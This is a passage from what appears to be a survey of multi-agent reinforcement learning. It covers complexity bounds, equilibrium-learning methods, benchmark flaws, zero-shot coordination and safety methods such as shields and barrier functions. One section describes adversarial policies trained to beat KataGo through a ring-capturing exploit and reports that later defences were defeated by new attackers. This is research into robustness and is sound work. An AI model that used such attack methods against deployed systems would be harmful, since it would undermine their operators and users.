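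One of the results about games that lost their support concerns choosing a good equilibrium. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein had proved in 2015 that, under ETH, finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest total reward takes about N^log N steps for two agents with N actions each. In September 2026, Golowich had used ETH for "free games", a one-step version of teamwork under partial observation in which two partners receive separate random questions and share a reward that depends on both answers. The bound for estimating the best achievable reward to within ε was roughly N^(log N/ε²), where N is now the size of the reward table.

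These bounds may still be true without the proof, and most of them can probably be recovered. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, also unproved, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast. The paper proves that many bounds survive under this hypothesis with a tiny loss in the exponent. The typical proof about games turns a 3-SAT problem with n variables into a game with a table of size N ≈ 2^√n, so 2ⁿ steps become N^(log N). Under the weaker hypothesis, the same calculation gives N^((log N)^(1−2ε)), which is still more than polynomial.

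The results of Rubinstein and Golowich on approximate Nash equilibria assumed "ETH for PPAD", a separate conjecture about the problem of following arrows. OpenAI's algorithm doesn't refute this conjecture. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states Rubinstein's theorem in a form that would fail only if someone cut the exponent for that problem from n to a smaller fixed power of n, and the new algorithms didn't achieve such a cut even for 3-SAT. Still, people now have less reason to trust the conjecture, because it was modelled on one that turned out to be false.

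| Result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth uncoupled rules don't always reach Nash equilibria (Hart and Mas-Colell) | nothing unproved | unchanged |
| Continuous rules don't always reach Nash equilibria (Milionis and colleagues) | nothing unproved | unchanged |
| Teams under partial observation have no polynomial-time planner (Bernstein and colleagues) | nothing unproved | unchanged |
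| Approximate Nash equilibria can take exponentially many trials (Rubinstein) | nothing unproved | unchanged |
| Nash and stationary coarse correlated equilibria have no polynomial-time algorithm (Daskalakis and colleagues for the latter) | some PPAD problems are hard | unchanged |
| Near-optimal running times for approximate two-player Nash equilibria (Rubinstein; Golowich) | ETH for PPAD | not refuted, but less secure |
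| Slow search for the best equilibrium (Braverman and colleagues) and for the value of free games (Golowich) | ETH | lost that support; probably survive in a weaker form |

The new algorithms have no practical use for engineers. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type beat older ones only above about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. But the algorithms give us less reason to rely on a conjecture just because it has stood for decades. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that lower bounds that don't depend on any hypothesis matter more than ever.

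### Where learning provably works

The strongest positive results are for two agents with opposite interests. Suppose they play a zero-sum game many times, and each ends up with average regret of at most ε. If agent 1's average reward is v, then no fixed action would have earned it more than v + ε against agent 2's record of play, and no fixed action by agent 2 would have held it below v − ε against agent 1's record. Each record defines a randomised policy that plays each action as often as the agent did. Neither agent could gain more than 2ε by changing policy alone, so the two policies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, the agents' current policies can keep cycling while these average policies converge.

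Shapley's 1953 paper gave a method for solving zero-sum Markov games with known rules. It treats each state as a one-step game whose rewards include the discounted value of the next state, solves all of these games, updates the values and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95, about 135 passes make it a thousand times smaller. The method works because a zero-sum game has a single value. In the Stag Hunt, it wouldn't determine whether to carry back the 4 from hunting stag or the 2 from hunting hare.

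Adding agents removes this advantage. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose reward is the negative of the other two players' total. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that zero-sum games between two teams are also PPAD-hard when each agent's reward is the sum of its rewards from two-agent games.

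If every agent has low regret, the record of their joint play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, whatever their interests, because each agent would gain almost nothing by switching to a fixed action. The Hedge rule, which gives more weight to actions that would have earned more, keeps average regret below √(ln A/(2T)) after T rounds, for A actions and rewards between 0 and 1.

Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. Hedge needs about 8,050 rounds to bring each agent's regret down to 0.01, so the agents try fewer than one in a thousand of the joint actions. That many rounds is enough only if each agent finds out after every round what all five of its actions would have earned. An agent that sees only the reward for the action it took needs several times as many.

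V-learning, which Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, extends this to Markov games with unknown rules. Each agent works as follows:

1. It keeps one estimate of the return from each state at each step, instead of a value for every joint action.
2. In each state, a no-regret rule picks one of its own actions.
3. It scores that action by the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state.
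4. It moves its estimate for the current state towards that score.

The number of episodes needed grows roughly as H⁵SA/ε², where H is the length of an episode, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any single agent has. For the ten agents, A is 5, whereas the number of joint actions is 9,765,625. Rubinstein's exponential bound concerns Nash equilibria, so it doesn't contradict this result. The drawback is that the final policies depend on the history of play and on random numbers that all the agents share.

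The results so far allow any mixture of interests but guarantee something weaker than Nash equilibrium. Theorists can instead keep Nash equilibrium as the goal and restrict the game. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ that changes by exactly as much as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Every fully observed cooperative game is a Markov potential game, with the shared return as Φ. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021), Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved that independent policy gradient finds an ε-Nash equilibrium in these games after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², given exact gradients and small enough steps.

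The proof uses the fact that each agent's gradient of its own return is also its part of the gradient of Φ, so Φ increases when all the agents take a small gradient step at once. Once Φ stops increasing, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, because each faces a single-agent problem in which policy gradient has no poor local optima. When gradients are estimated from samples, the bound on the amount of data needed grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

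A higher Φ doesn't always mean higher rewards. The Stag Hunt has a potential:

| | Agent 2: stag | Agent 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: stag | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1: hare | 0 | 2 |

If agent 1 switches from stag to hare while agent 2 hunts hare, its reward and Φ both rise from 0 to 2. If it switches while agent 2 hunts stag, its reward falls from 4 to 3 and Φ falls from 1 to 0. Φ is highest at the equilibrium where both hunt hare, which gives each agent half the reward it gets when both hunt stag. Noisy independent learners tend to select the equilibrium that is safer against a partner's mistakes over the one with the higher reward, and Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency among the traps of the field.

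### From tables to neural networks

Nearly all these positive results assume that the agents see the full state and store a separate entry for each one. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to give more than a billion states. Even for a small problem with 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.1, the V-learning bound is about 5 billion episodes before counting constants and logarithms. This is an upper limit for the worst case, so agents may need far fewer episodes, but engineers can't use the bound to work out how many.

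Theorists have replaced the number of states with the number of features in some of these bounds. Cui, Zhang and Du did so in 2023 for agents whose values are weighted sums of known features. Their proof doesn't cover deep networks, which learn their own features during training.

Some steps in the proofs also fail when agents use neural networks. The argument for potential games requires that an agent can improve its policy in one state without changing it in others. In a network, the same weights affect many states, so learning can level off at a policy that is poor even for a single agent. An equilibrium may also not exist. If both players in matching pennies use networks that always pick the same action in the same situation, one of them can always gain by switching. Nash's theorem relies on agents being free to randomise in any proportion, and a network of limited size may not be able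 to represent every mixture required. The programs that people run also do not fully meet the conditions of the theorem on sequential updates.

The negative results carry over to neural networks much better. However it is trained, a network is a computer program, and someone could give it the small games used in the proofs. So if PPAD problems are hard, no architecture can find a Nash equilibrium quickly in every game. But this limit is about the worst case, and the games in the proofs are built from logic gates and tiling puzzles. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* shows that the hardness persists after small random changes to the rewards, but also warns that real problems may be easy.

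### A map or a distraction?

A skeptic could argue that the theory is too remote from the choices engineers face to be useful. No theorem here would have predicted that MAPPO would succeed in one simulated kitchen and fail in the other, or that independent PPO would do well in StarCraft. The theory often classes all cooperative tasks with partial observation as NEXP-complete, although some are easy in practice. And the hardness of finding an equilibrium may not matter to a designer who doesn't want one.

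Poker is the best evidence for the opposite view. Researchers already knew that low regret leads to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and in 2007 Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues turned this into a practical algorithm for games with hidden cards. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues used a variant of it to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁴ decision points. The policy they computed was so close to equilibrium that a lifetime of play wouldn't be enough for an opponent to establish with statistical confidence that they were beating it. They proved this by calculating how much the best possible opponent would win.

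Brown and Sandholm then used the same family of methods in Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The guarantee doesn't extend to six players, so the designers had to rely on test matches to show that Pluribus plays well.

The theory can help engineers see where to be careful. It is most useful before training, when an engineer can still change the problem by adding a clock, a shared random number or a communication link, or by dropping the requirement of a Nash equilibrium. It is much less useful for choosing between two neural-network methods on a fixed task. The theory would be more useful if researchers knew which real tasks resemble the hard cases in the proofs. They could start by measuring how the data needed to reach a given distance from equilibrium grows as they add agents to practical tasks, such as those in warehouses and traffic.

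## Whether test results carry over to new partners, opponents and conditions

An engineer choosing between two neural-network methods gets little help from the theorems and has to rely on test scores. The scores are useful only if the methods still perform well when another laboratory repeats the test, when the agents meet partners they didn't train with, and when an opponent is looking for a weakness. Researchers have checked all three cases and found that good scores often don't carry over.

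### How reliable the scores are

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on cooperative agents from 2016 to 2022. A third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty. QMIX was the most popular algorithm in the collection, yet its reported win rates on the same StarCraft map varied widely. Some of the variation remained even between papers that used the same game version and amount of training. A new method can therefore seem to beat QMIX because the new method's developers ran QMIX badly.

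The choice of maps also affects how algorithms compare. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data, QMIX was clearly better than the simpler VDN across all 14 maps. When they kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection in published work, QMIX had no advantage and VDN seemed to learn faster.

Luck has a large effect when there are few training runs. Each run starts from different random numbers, and two runs of the same program can produce very different results. If two methods are equally good, the one with the luckier runs gets the higher average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that, with five runs per task on a set of Atari games, comparing averages made a useless change look helpful more than half the time. Those were single-agent tests, but many multi-agent comparisons, including HAPPO's striking result on the humanoid,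 used only three runs.

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard: ten training runs per method, the same computing budget for tuning every method, confidence intervals, and a fixed set of maps chosen by the people who built the environment. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) examined 29 papers from the rest of 2022 and found little improvement. The share of papers that reported their evaluation runs had fallen from 75% to 63%, and results for QMIX still varied on all but the easy maps. This was a weak test of the proposal, however, because it had come out only in September 2022.

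Evaluation practice is still uneven. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) uses three runs per configuration and reports that its seed setting doesn't control the random numbers in training, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. *Rollout Cards* (2026), an audit of 50 popular code repositories for agents and reinforcement learning, found none that shows failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Researchers could fix most of these problems with more computing time and better record-keeping, but even a careful test can measure the wrong thing.

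### Winning without looking

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether agents in SMAC need to see the battle. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that received only their own index number and the current time step as input. With no view of the battle to react to, these agents could only learn a script, such as moving left at step 5 and firing at step 9.

On several maps, the scripted MAPPO team won as often as a team with normal observations. In the battles of 8 units against 9 and 27 against 30, the scripted team did worse but still had high win rates. There were only four maps where neither algorithm could learn a good script.

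Scripts work because every battle on a SMAC map starts with the same units in the same places, and little that happens afterwards is random. In a game with no randomness, some fixed sequence of joint actions is optimal, so agents can memorise it. As a second check, Ellis and colleagues had a network predict QMIX's value estimates from the time step alone. For most of a battle, its typical error was 5–10% of the average value.

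On maps that a script can win, the old rankings may still correctly show which methods are better at finding a sequence of moves, which can be hard. But a high score on these maps doesn't show that the agents can cooperate when each sees only part of the battle, which is what researchers were using SMAC to measure. MAPPO's biggest lead over QMIX was in the battle of 6 against 8, one of the four maps where scripts fail, so the script test gives no reason to doubt that lead. The results for 27 against 30 and 8 against 9 are more doubtful.

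SMACv2, the replacement, draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each battle. The scripted team couldn't learn a good policy on any of its maps. The ranking of the methods also changed, with QMIX generally doing better than MAPPO. MAPPO performed almost the same as IPPO, so MAPPO's shared critic seems to have added little. These results come from three runs each, and MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training stopped.

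Ellis and colleagues also built a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. The others have to infer the enemy's presence from what their teammate does. Agents that nearly solved some of these battles with normal sight struggled to reach even modest win rates in this variant.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, looked for similar shortcuts in 37 popular test scenarios. If a task hides important information, an agent that remembers earlier observations should beat one that sees only the current one. They trained both kinds of agent with IPPO and MAPPO, ten runs each, and memory gave a significant advantage in 16 scenarios (43%). The share rises to half if we exclude five simulated kitchens, which hide nothing from the agents.

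Memory helped in all 12 StarCraft-style battles, which came from a faster remake of SMAC. It didn't help in any of the 11 newer kitchens that hide information, and it didn't help significantly in Hanabi. The Hanabi result may be due to the algorithms, since a player who can't see its own cards should benefit from remembering hints. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what these algorithms learned, and that stronger ones might use memory where these didn't.

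Researchers still use the old SMAC maps. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) reports results on five of them and on three maps from SMACv2. One of the five is a map on which the scripted MAPPO team played as well as the normal MAPPO team.

Rankings of methods also carry over poorly from one game to another. In the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, EMC, which had done well in StarCraft, took an average of 19 days to train on the three warehouse tasks. The plain method MAA2C took nine hours and scored higher on all three. HAPPO, which comes from the family of methods with proofs, beat MAPPO on two of the warehouse tasks but scored zero on six of the seven foraging tasks.

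### Partners from another training run

An agent's return depends on its partners' policies, so a score in a cooperative game measures the whole team. In most tests, the team's members have trained only with each other, through self-play.

In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points, and rely on hints about their own hidden cards. Suppose that early in training one agent hints "blue", its partner plays the leftmost card, and this happens to work. The reward makes both more likely to do it again, until the hint comes to mean "play your leftmost card", even if that card isn't blue. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this as an example of the private conventions that raise scores in self-play. Another pair might use "red" for the same purpose, and players from different pairs would then misread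 each other's hints.

Scores can fall sharply when agents play with new partners. In two-player Hanabi, agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged about 24 points with their own partners but about 2.5 with partners from a separate run of the same program. Each original pair could have been at a Nash equilibrium, because neither player would gain by abandoning their shared signalling code while the other kept using it. A proof that training converges to an equilibrium therefore wouldn't have prevented this failure.

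Working well with partners never met in training is called zero-shot coordination. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get the lever's reward if they choose the same one, and nothing otherwise. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so two strangers who both aim for the higher reward will match only one time in nine and get 0.11 on average. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

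Other-Play trains agents to reason this way. A symmetry, written φ, is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Self-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest joint return J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

Each agent must therefore do well with a partner whose labels are shuffled. In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of renaming the five colours. At the start of each training game, the program shuffles the colours separately for each agent. A secret code based on "blue" becomes useless, because the partner may see the hint as "green". The literal information in a hint survives, because the program renames the partner's cards in the same way.

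Hu and colleagues prove that if one agent's designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can't do better with a different learning rule, and that no other pair of rules with this property gives a higher return. The proof assumes that the designers share no labels for the actions and states, but people usually share some. For example, two drivers who both know that their country drives on the left don't need to treat the two sides as interchangeable.

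With Other-Play and an extra task of predicting facts about their own cards, agents in two-player Hanabi averaged about 22 points with partners from other runs. Hu and colleagues also report higher scores than self-play agents with human partners, though they call these results preliminary. Larger teams are harder. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives the scores of Other-Play agents in three-player games:

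| Teammates | Average score |
|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 23.98 |
| Agents from other runs | 17.36 |
| Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players | 12.18 |

The paper's own method does more to discourage codes. Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed, known policy, so it has no reason to read a private meaning into them. These agents lost much less when they switched partners, and they did better with Clone Bot than Other-Play agents did.

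Other-Play needs someone to list the game's symmetries, which is easy for card colours and difficult for most real tasks. It also misses choices that are equally good but not symmetric. Suppose two agents can match on one action and get a reward of 1 now, or match on another and get 1 a step later, with no discounting. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so it isn't a symmetry of the game, but separately trained agents still have no reason to prefer one action to the other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search for relabellings that turn one top-scoring policy into another. This needs no list and covers equally good choices whether or not they are symmetric. The paper reports that separately trained agents coordinate better with these relabellings than with the game's own symmetries.

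All of these methods work best when every designer follows the same recipe. Self-driving car companies could agree on one through a standards body, but the pedestrians their cars encounter won't follow it.

### The shortcut is optional

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents rely on conventions because they can't do anything better. In their game, four agents each chose an action and predicted what the others would choose, and they shared a reward for correct predictions. Each agent saw only what its two neighbours did on the previous step, except for some "blind" agents, which saw nothing. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules.

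| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two partners replaced |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the rest because agents can predict their teammates perfectly if they all do the same predictable thing. When the partners changed, agents that could see lost about as much as blind ones, so they had apparently made little use of their observations.

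The researchers then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting from a random point each time, so no convention could work. The agents with memory learned to recognise where their partners were in the cycle, and the blind agents failed. The same kind of network could learn to respond to its partners when the task required it. This is good news for people who rely on testing, because it suggests that better tasks may produce better agents without any change to the algorithm. But the game is very simple, and the new partners followed only a few fixed patterns.

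Teams can also change in size. *PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) trained agents in teams of varying sizes. During training, a central network summarises the team information each agent needs, and the agent learns to predict that summary from its own observations. On three sets of tasks, this gave higher returns than MAPPO and IPPO, including with team sizes that hadn't occurred in training. A warehouse that adds robots could use such a method, but the added robots would have to run the same policy, so it doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar partners.

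### A Go program and an opponent built to beat it

A new partner may fail to understand an agent by accident, but an opponent has a reason to look for the agent's mistakes. The best-known example of an opponent doing this comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a free program that learned Go mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human professional.

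Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They rewarded this attacker for winning against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took at most 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

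The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Some Go players had dismissed an earlier attack because it depended on a technicality in the scoring rules, but the ring attack wins by capturing stones in the ordinary way.

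Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's co-authors, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won over 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server without computer assistance. The attacker's designers needed to practise on a copy of KataGo to find the weakness, but a person could then exploit it without one.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The second was several rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design. The defences stopped some known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against the three defended programs. Most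 of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

These results are from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. They still show that patching a known weakness doesn't necessarily remove it. Go should be a favourable case for a defender, since the rules never change, games are easy to simulate, and the program is already far better than any human. A delivery robot or an automated trader has none of these advantages, although an attacker may also find it harder to get a copy of the system to practise on.

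### Broader training, harder tests and theorems

The natural remedy is to train and test under more varied conditions, and it often works. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prepares teams for breakdowns by adding a program that learns which agent to make malfunction, and when. The program is penalised for each malfunction, so it concentrates on moments when a failure would do the most harm. In a traffic simulation, it caused malfunctions mostly at junctions, entrances and exits. The trained teams coped better with failures, improving by up to 116.7% on SMACv2 and 44.6% on a foraging task. The researchers also proved that an idealised version of the method converges, but they note that the proof doesn't extend directly to deep networks, so a user would have to rely on the tests.

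Variety has worked much less well where agents need each other's help. In *Certifying cooperation*, agents have to reach exits past deadly lasers, and an agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that a teammate can pass. The researchers used a logic solver to separate the layouts that required agents to help each other from those that didn't. Where no help was necessary, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents reaching an exit on new layouts from 31% to 81%. Whole teams succeeded in up to 79% of attempts.

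On new layouts where help was necessary, whole teams succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts, however varied their training. More individual agents did reach their exits, which raised the average score, so someone who looked only at that score would have thought the agents were learning to cooperate. The teams may have failed because training was too short, or because the algorithms were too weak at discovering an action that brings no immediate reward.

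Here too, researchers discovered nearly all of the problems by running better experiments, and theorems wouldn't have caught most of them in advance. No existing theorem would have revealed that KataGo misjudges rings, or that a pair of Hanabi players would use "blue" to mean "leftmost". HAPPO scored zero at foraging despite its improvement theorem.

Theory did help researchers decide which experiments to run. Ellis and colleagues tried scripted teams because a game without randomness always has an optimal script. Other-Play came from a precise account of which choices strangers have no way to agree on. The weakness in KataGo also fits a distinction that game theorists had drawn long before. An equilibrium policy for Go would keep its guaranteed minimum even against an opponent designed to beat it, but a program that beats other strong programs has no such guarantee. For example, a rock-paper-scissors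 player that has only faced scissors can win every game by always playing rock, and would then lose to an opponent that plays paper.

Researchers could calculate the most that their limit hold'em program would lose on average, but nobody can do that for full-sized Go. Developers can train an attacker, as Wang and colleagues did, before they release a system, but this only shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the attack they find. If the attacker fails, a better one may still succeed.

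## Whether safety can be secured by limits placed around learned policies

A convergence proof describes only where the agents' policies go as the updates continue. It doesn't show how often a finished policy will cause an accident, and neither does a failed attack. Once engineers freeze a policy and put it to use, they need evidence about how it behaves. If the agents keep learning in use, engineers also need evidence about where the updates lead, since next month's policy may differ from the one that passed the tests.

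### What a clean record proves

The usual evidence about a frozen policy is a run of trials without a failure. If the policy fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of N clean trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below 5% whenever p is larger than about 3/N. So N clean trials show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. For example, warehouse robots that complete 1,000 trips without a collision could still have a collision rate of about three per thousand trips.

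Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would therefore need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate has to be based on nearly a hundred deaths.

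Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 56.7 million miles in several American cities by the end of January 2025, and have driven much further since. In a 2025 study, the company's researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over those 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same places, with a wide margin of error, from 39% to 99%. This is good evidence that the cars hurt fewer people, though 56.7 million miles is only a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires for deaths.

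The 3/N bound applies only to the policy and conditions that were tested. If engineers retrain the policy, the count of trials strictly starts again at zero, although they may have good reasons to think a small change is harmless. The bound also stops applying if the other agents change, as KataGo's users found. The trials are not always independent, either. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a million miles in sunshine are little evidence of how the fleet will drive on the first day of snow, when all the cars may make the same mistake.

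Other people also share the road while a self-driving car builds up its safety record, so engineers would like some assurance that the car is safe before it drives its first mile.

### Penalties, budgets and limits in every state

The simplest approach is to penalize agents heavily for accidents. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, explained in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) why this works badly for rare events. If an ordinary trip has a return between −1 and 1, and one trip in a million ends in an accident, the penalty must be around a million to affect the average much. The variance of the return is then about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)², or a million, so an agent needs roughly a million trips to estimate its average return to within 1. Most batches of experience contain no accident, and in the rare batch that does,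 the penalty would outweigh all the other returns.

A constrained Markov game separates safety from reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agents maximise their expected return J(π) subject to

J_c(π) ≤ b,

where J_c is the expected total cost and b is a budget. A common method trains the agents on the reward minus λ times the cost. The program raises λ while the agents exceed the budget and lowers it while they are under.

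However, the budget is an average. If a crash counts as 1 against a budget of 0.001 per trip, the agents may crash once in every thousand trips forever. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) imposes a stricter condition on cooperative agents. They must keep h(x) ≥ 0 at every step, where h(x) is a function that is negative when state x breaks a limit.

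Some states satisfy the limit but are already hopeless. A robot 5 metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but if it is moving at 4 metres per second and can slow by only 1 metre per second each second, it needs 8 metres to stop. Li and Azizan therefore define the safety value of a state as

V(x) = the smallest value of δᵗ⁺¹h(xₜ) over all future steps t,

where xₜ is the state t steps later and δ is a number slightly below 1 that helps the calculation converge. V(x) is at least zero exactly when the agents stay within the limit from then on. Each agent has two policies, one for staying safe and one for the task, and the method works as follows:

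1. The agents take turns, in random order, to change their safety policies. Each picks the action with the highest safety value, given the others' latest policies.
2. The program marks every state where V is at least zero. From these states, the safety policies can keep the team within the limit indefinitely.
3. Inside this region, the agents take turns to improve their task policies, choosing only actions that keep the team in the region.
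4. Outside it, the agents ignore the reward and follow their safety policies.
5. The program repeats these steps, and the region grows or stays the same each time.

An agent always has a permitted action in step 3, because its current action remains available after the agents before it have made their permitted changes. Because the agents take turns, the program also doesn't have to compare every joint action. Li and Azizan prove that the process converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase the return by changing alone while staying within the shared limit.

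The region of states marked safe may be smaller than it could be. For example, suppose two robots are carrying a tray towards a low doorway. The tray hits the frame if neither lowers it and tips over if only one does. Neither robot can make the team safer by changing its behaviour alone, so the method may never find the safe plan in which both lower the tray. This excludes some useful states, but it doesn't make the marked states unsafe.

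The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and exact calculations. Li and Azizan state that the strict convergence guarantee doesn't generally extend to MADAC, their neural-network version. They tested MADAC on three simulated robots, with each robot's joints divided among two to four agents, under limits such as a maximum speed and tilt. HAPPO, the turn-taking method described earlier, broke the limits heavily on all six tasks. MADAC earned much more reward than two existing safe methods, with no more violations. But on one robot it often broke the speed limit early in training, because it learned to run fast before it learned to slow down. Such violations could be expensive on a real machine.

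### Shields

A shield enforces a safety rule however badly the agents have learned, as long as its model of the environment is right. Engineers write down the rule and a simplified model, and a program computes in advance which joint actions could lead to a state where breaking the rule is eventually unavoidable. While the agents run, the shield allows safe actions and replaces the others.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) studies two designs: a central shield that checks the whole joint action, and several shields that each watch part of the environment. The central shield needs fast and reliable communication, and its table of joint actions soon becomes too large. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) shows how to split a central shield into one per agent,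 so that the agents don't have to communicate during use.

The two robots at the door show how splitting a central shield into separate ones restricts what the robots can do. A central shield needs to block only the joint action in which both go. With separate shields, every combination of individually permitted actions has to be safe, so if robot 1's shield permits going, robot 2's must forbid it. The robots then lose one of the two good outcomes, and robot 2 may wait a long time. If both shields forbid going, the robots are safe but never get through the door. Clocks could fix this by giving each robot its own turn, as long as the two clocks agree.

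Some shields only make unsafe actions less likely. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the policy's probability of each action by the estimated chance that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a robot goes 60% of the time and waits 40% of the time. If going is safe half the time and waiting is always safe, the products are 0.3 and 0.4, so after rescaling the robot goes about 43% of the time. The chance of a safe action rises from 70% to about 79%.

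Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in this sense, but note that the result doesn't guarantee safety at each step. With this softer approach, agents can still learn from an occasional bad action. The shield can also express norms for which an occasional breach is tolerable, such as hunting the stag, but this approach would be a poor choice for keeping two aircraft apart.

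### Barrier functions

For robots that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function, a method that Ames, Coogan and colleagues review in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019). They again choose a function h that is at least zero in safe states. Instead of checking a table, the program limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, the robots may approach danger quickly. As h nears zero they have to slow down, and at zero h may not fall at all. Under this condition h shrinks at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

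Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor and must stay at least 1 metre apart. The gap between them, d, closes at the sum of their speeds, so the condition is v₁ + v₂ ≤ α(d − 1). With α at 0.5 per second, the robots may close at 2 metres per second when they are 5 metres apart, at 0.5 when they are 2 metres apart, and not at all at 1 metre. Each robot can take half the allowance without communicating with the other. At a gap of 5 metres, if a robot's learned policy outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second, the program reduces it to 1, but it leaves an output of 0.6 unchanged.

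Real robots can't change speed instantly, so engineers have to include the stopping distance in the minimum gap between them. If two robots are closing at 2 metres per second and can together reduce that speed by 1 metre per second each second, they need 2 metres to stop. The gap also needs a margin for measurement error.

The guarantee also assumes that both robots obey the limit. Suppose one of them is replaced by a person who may walk towards the other at 1.5 metres per second. At a gap of 3 metres the allowance is 1 metre per second, so the robot would have to back away at 0.5 metres per second. If there is a wall behind it, no policy or limit can guarantee the gap.

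### Rules for sharing a road

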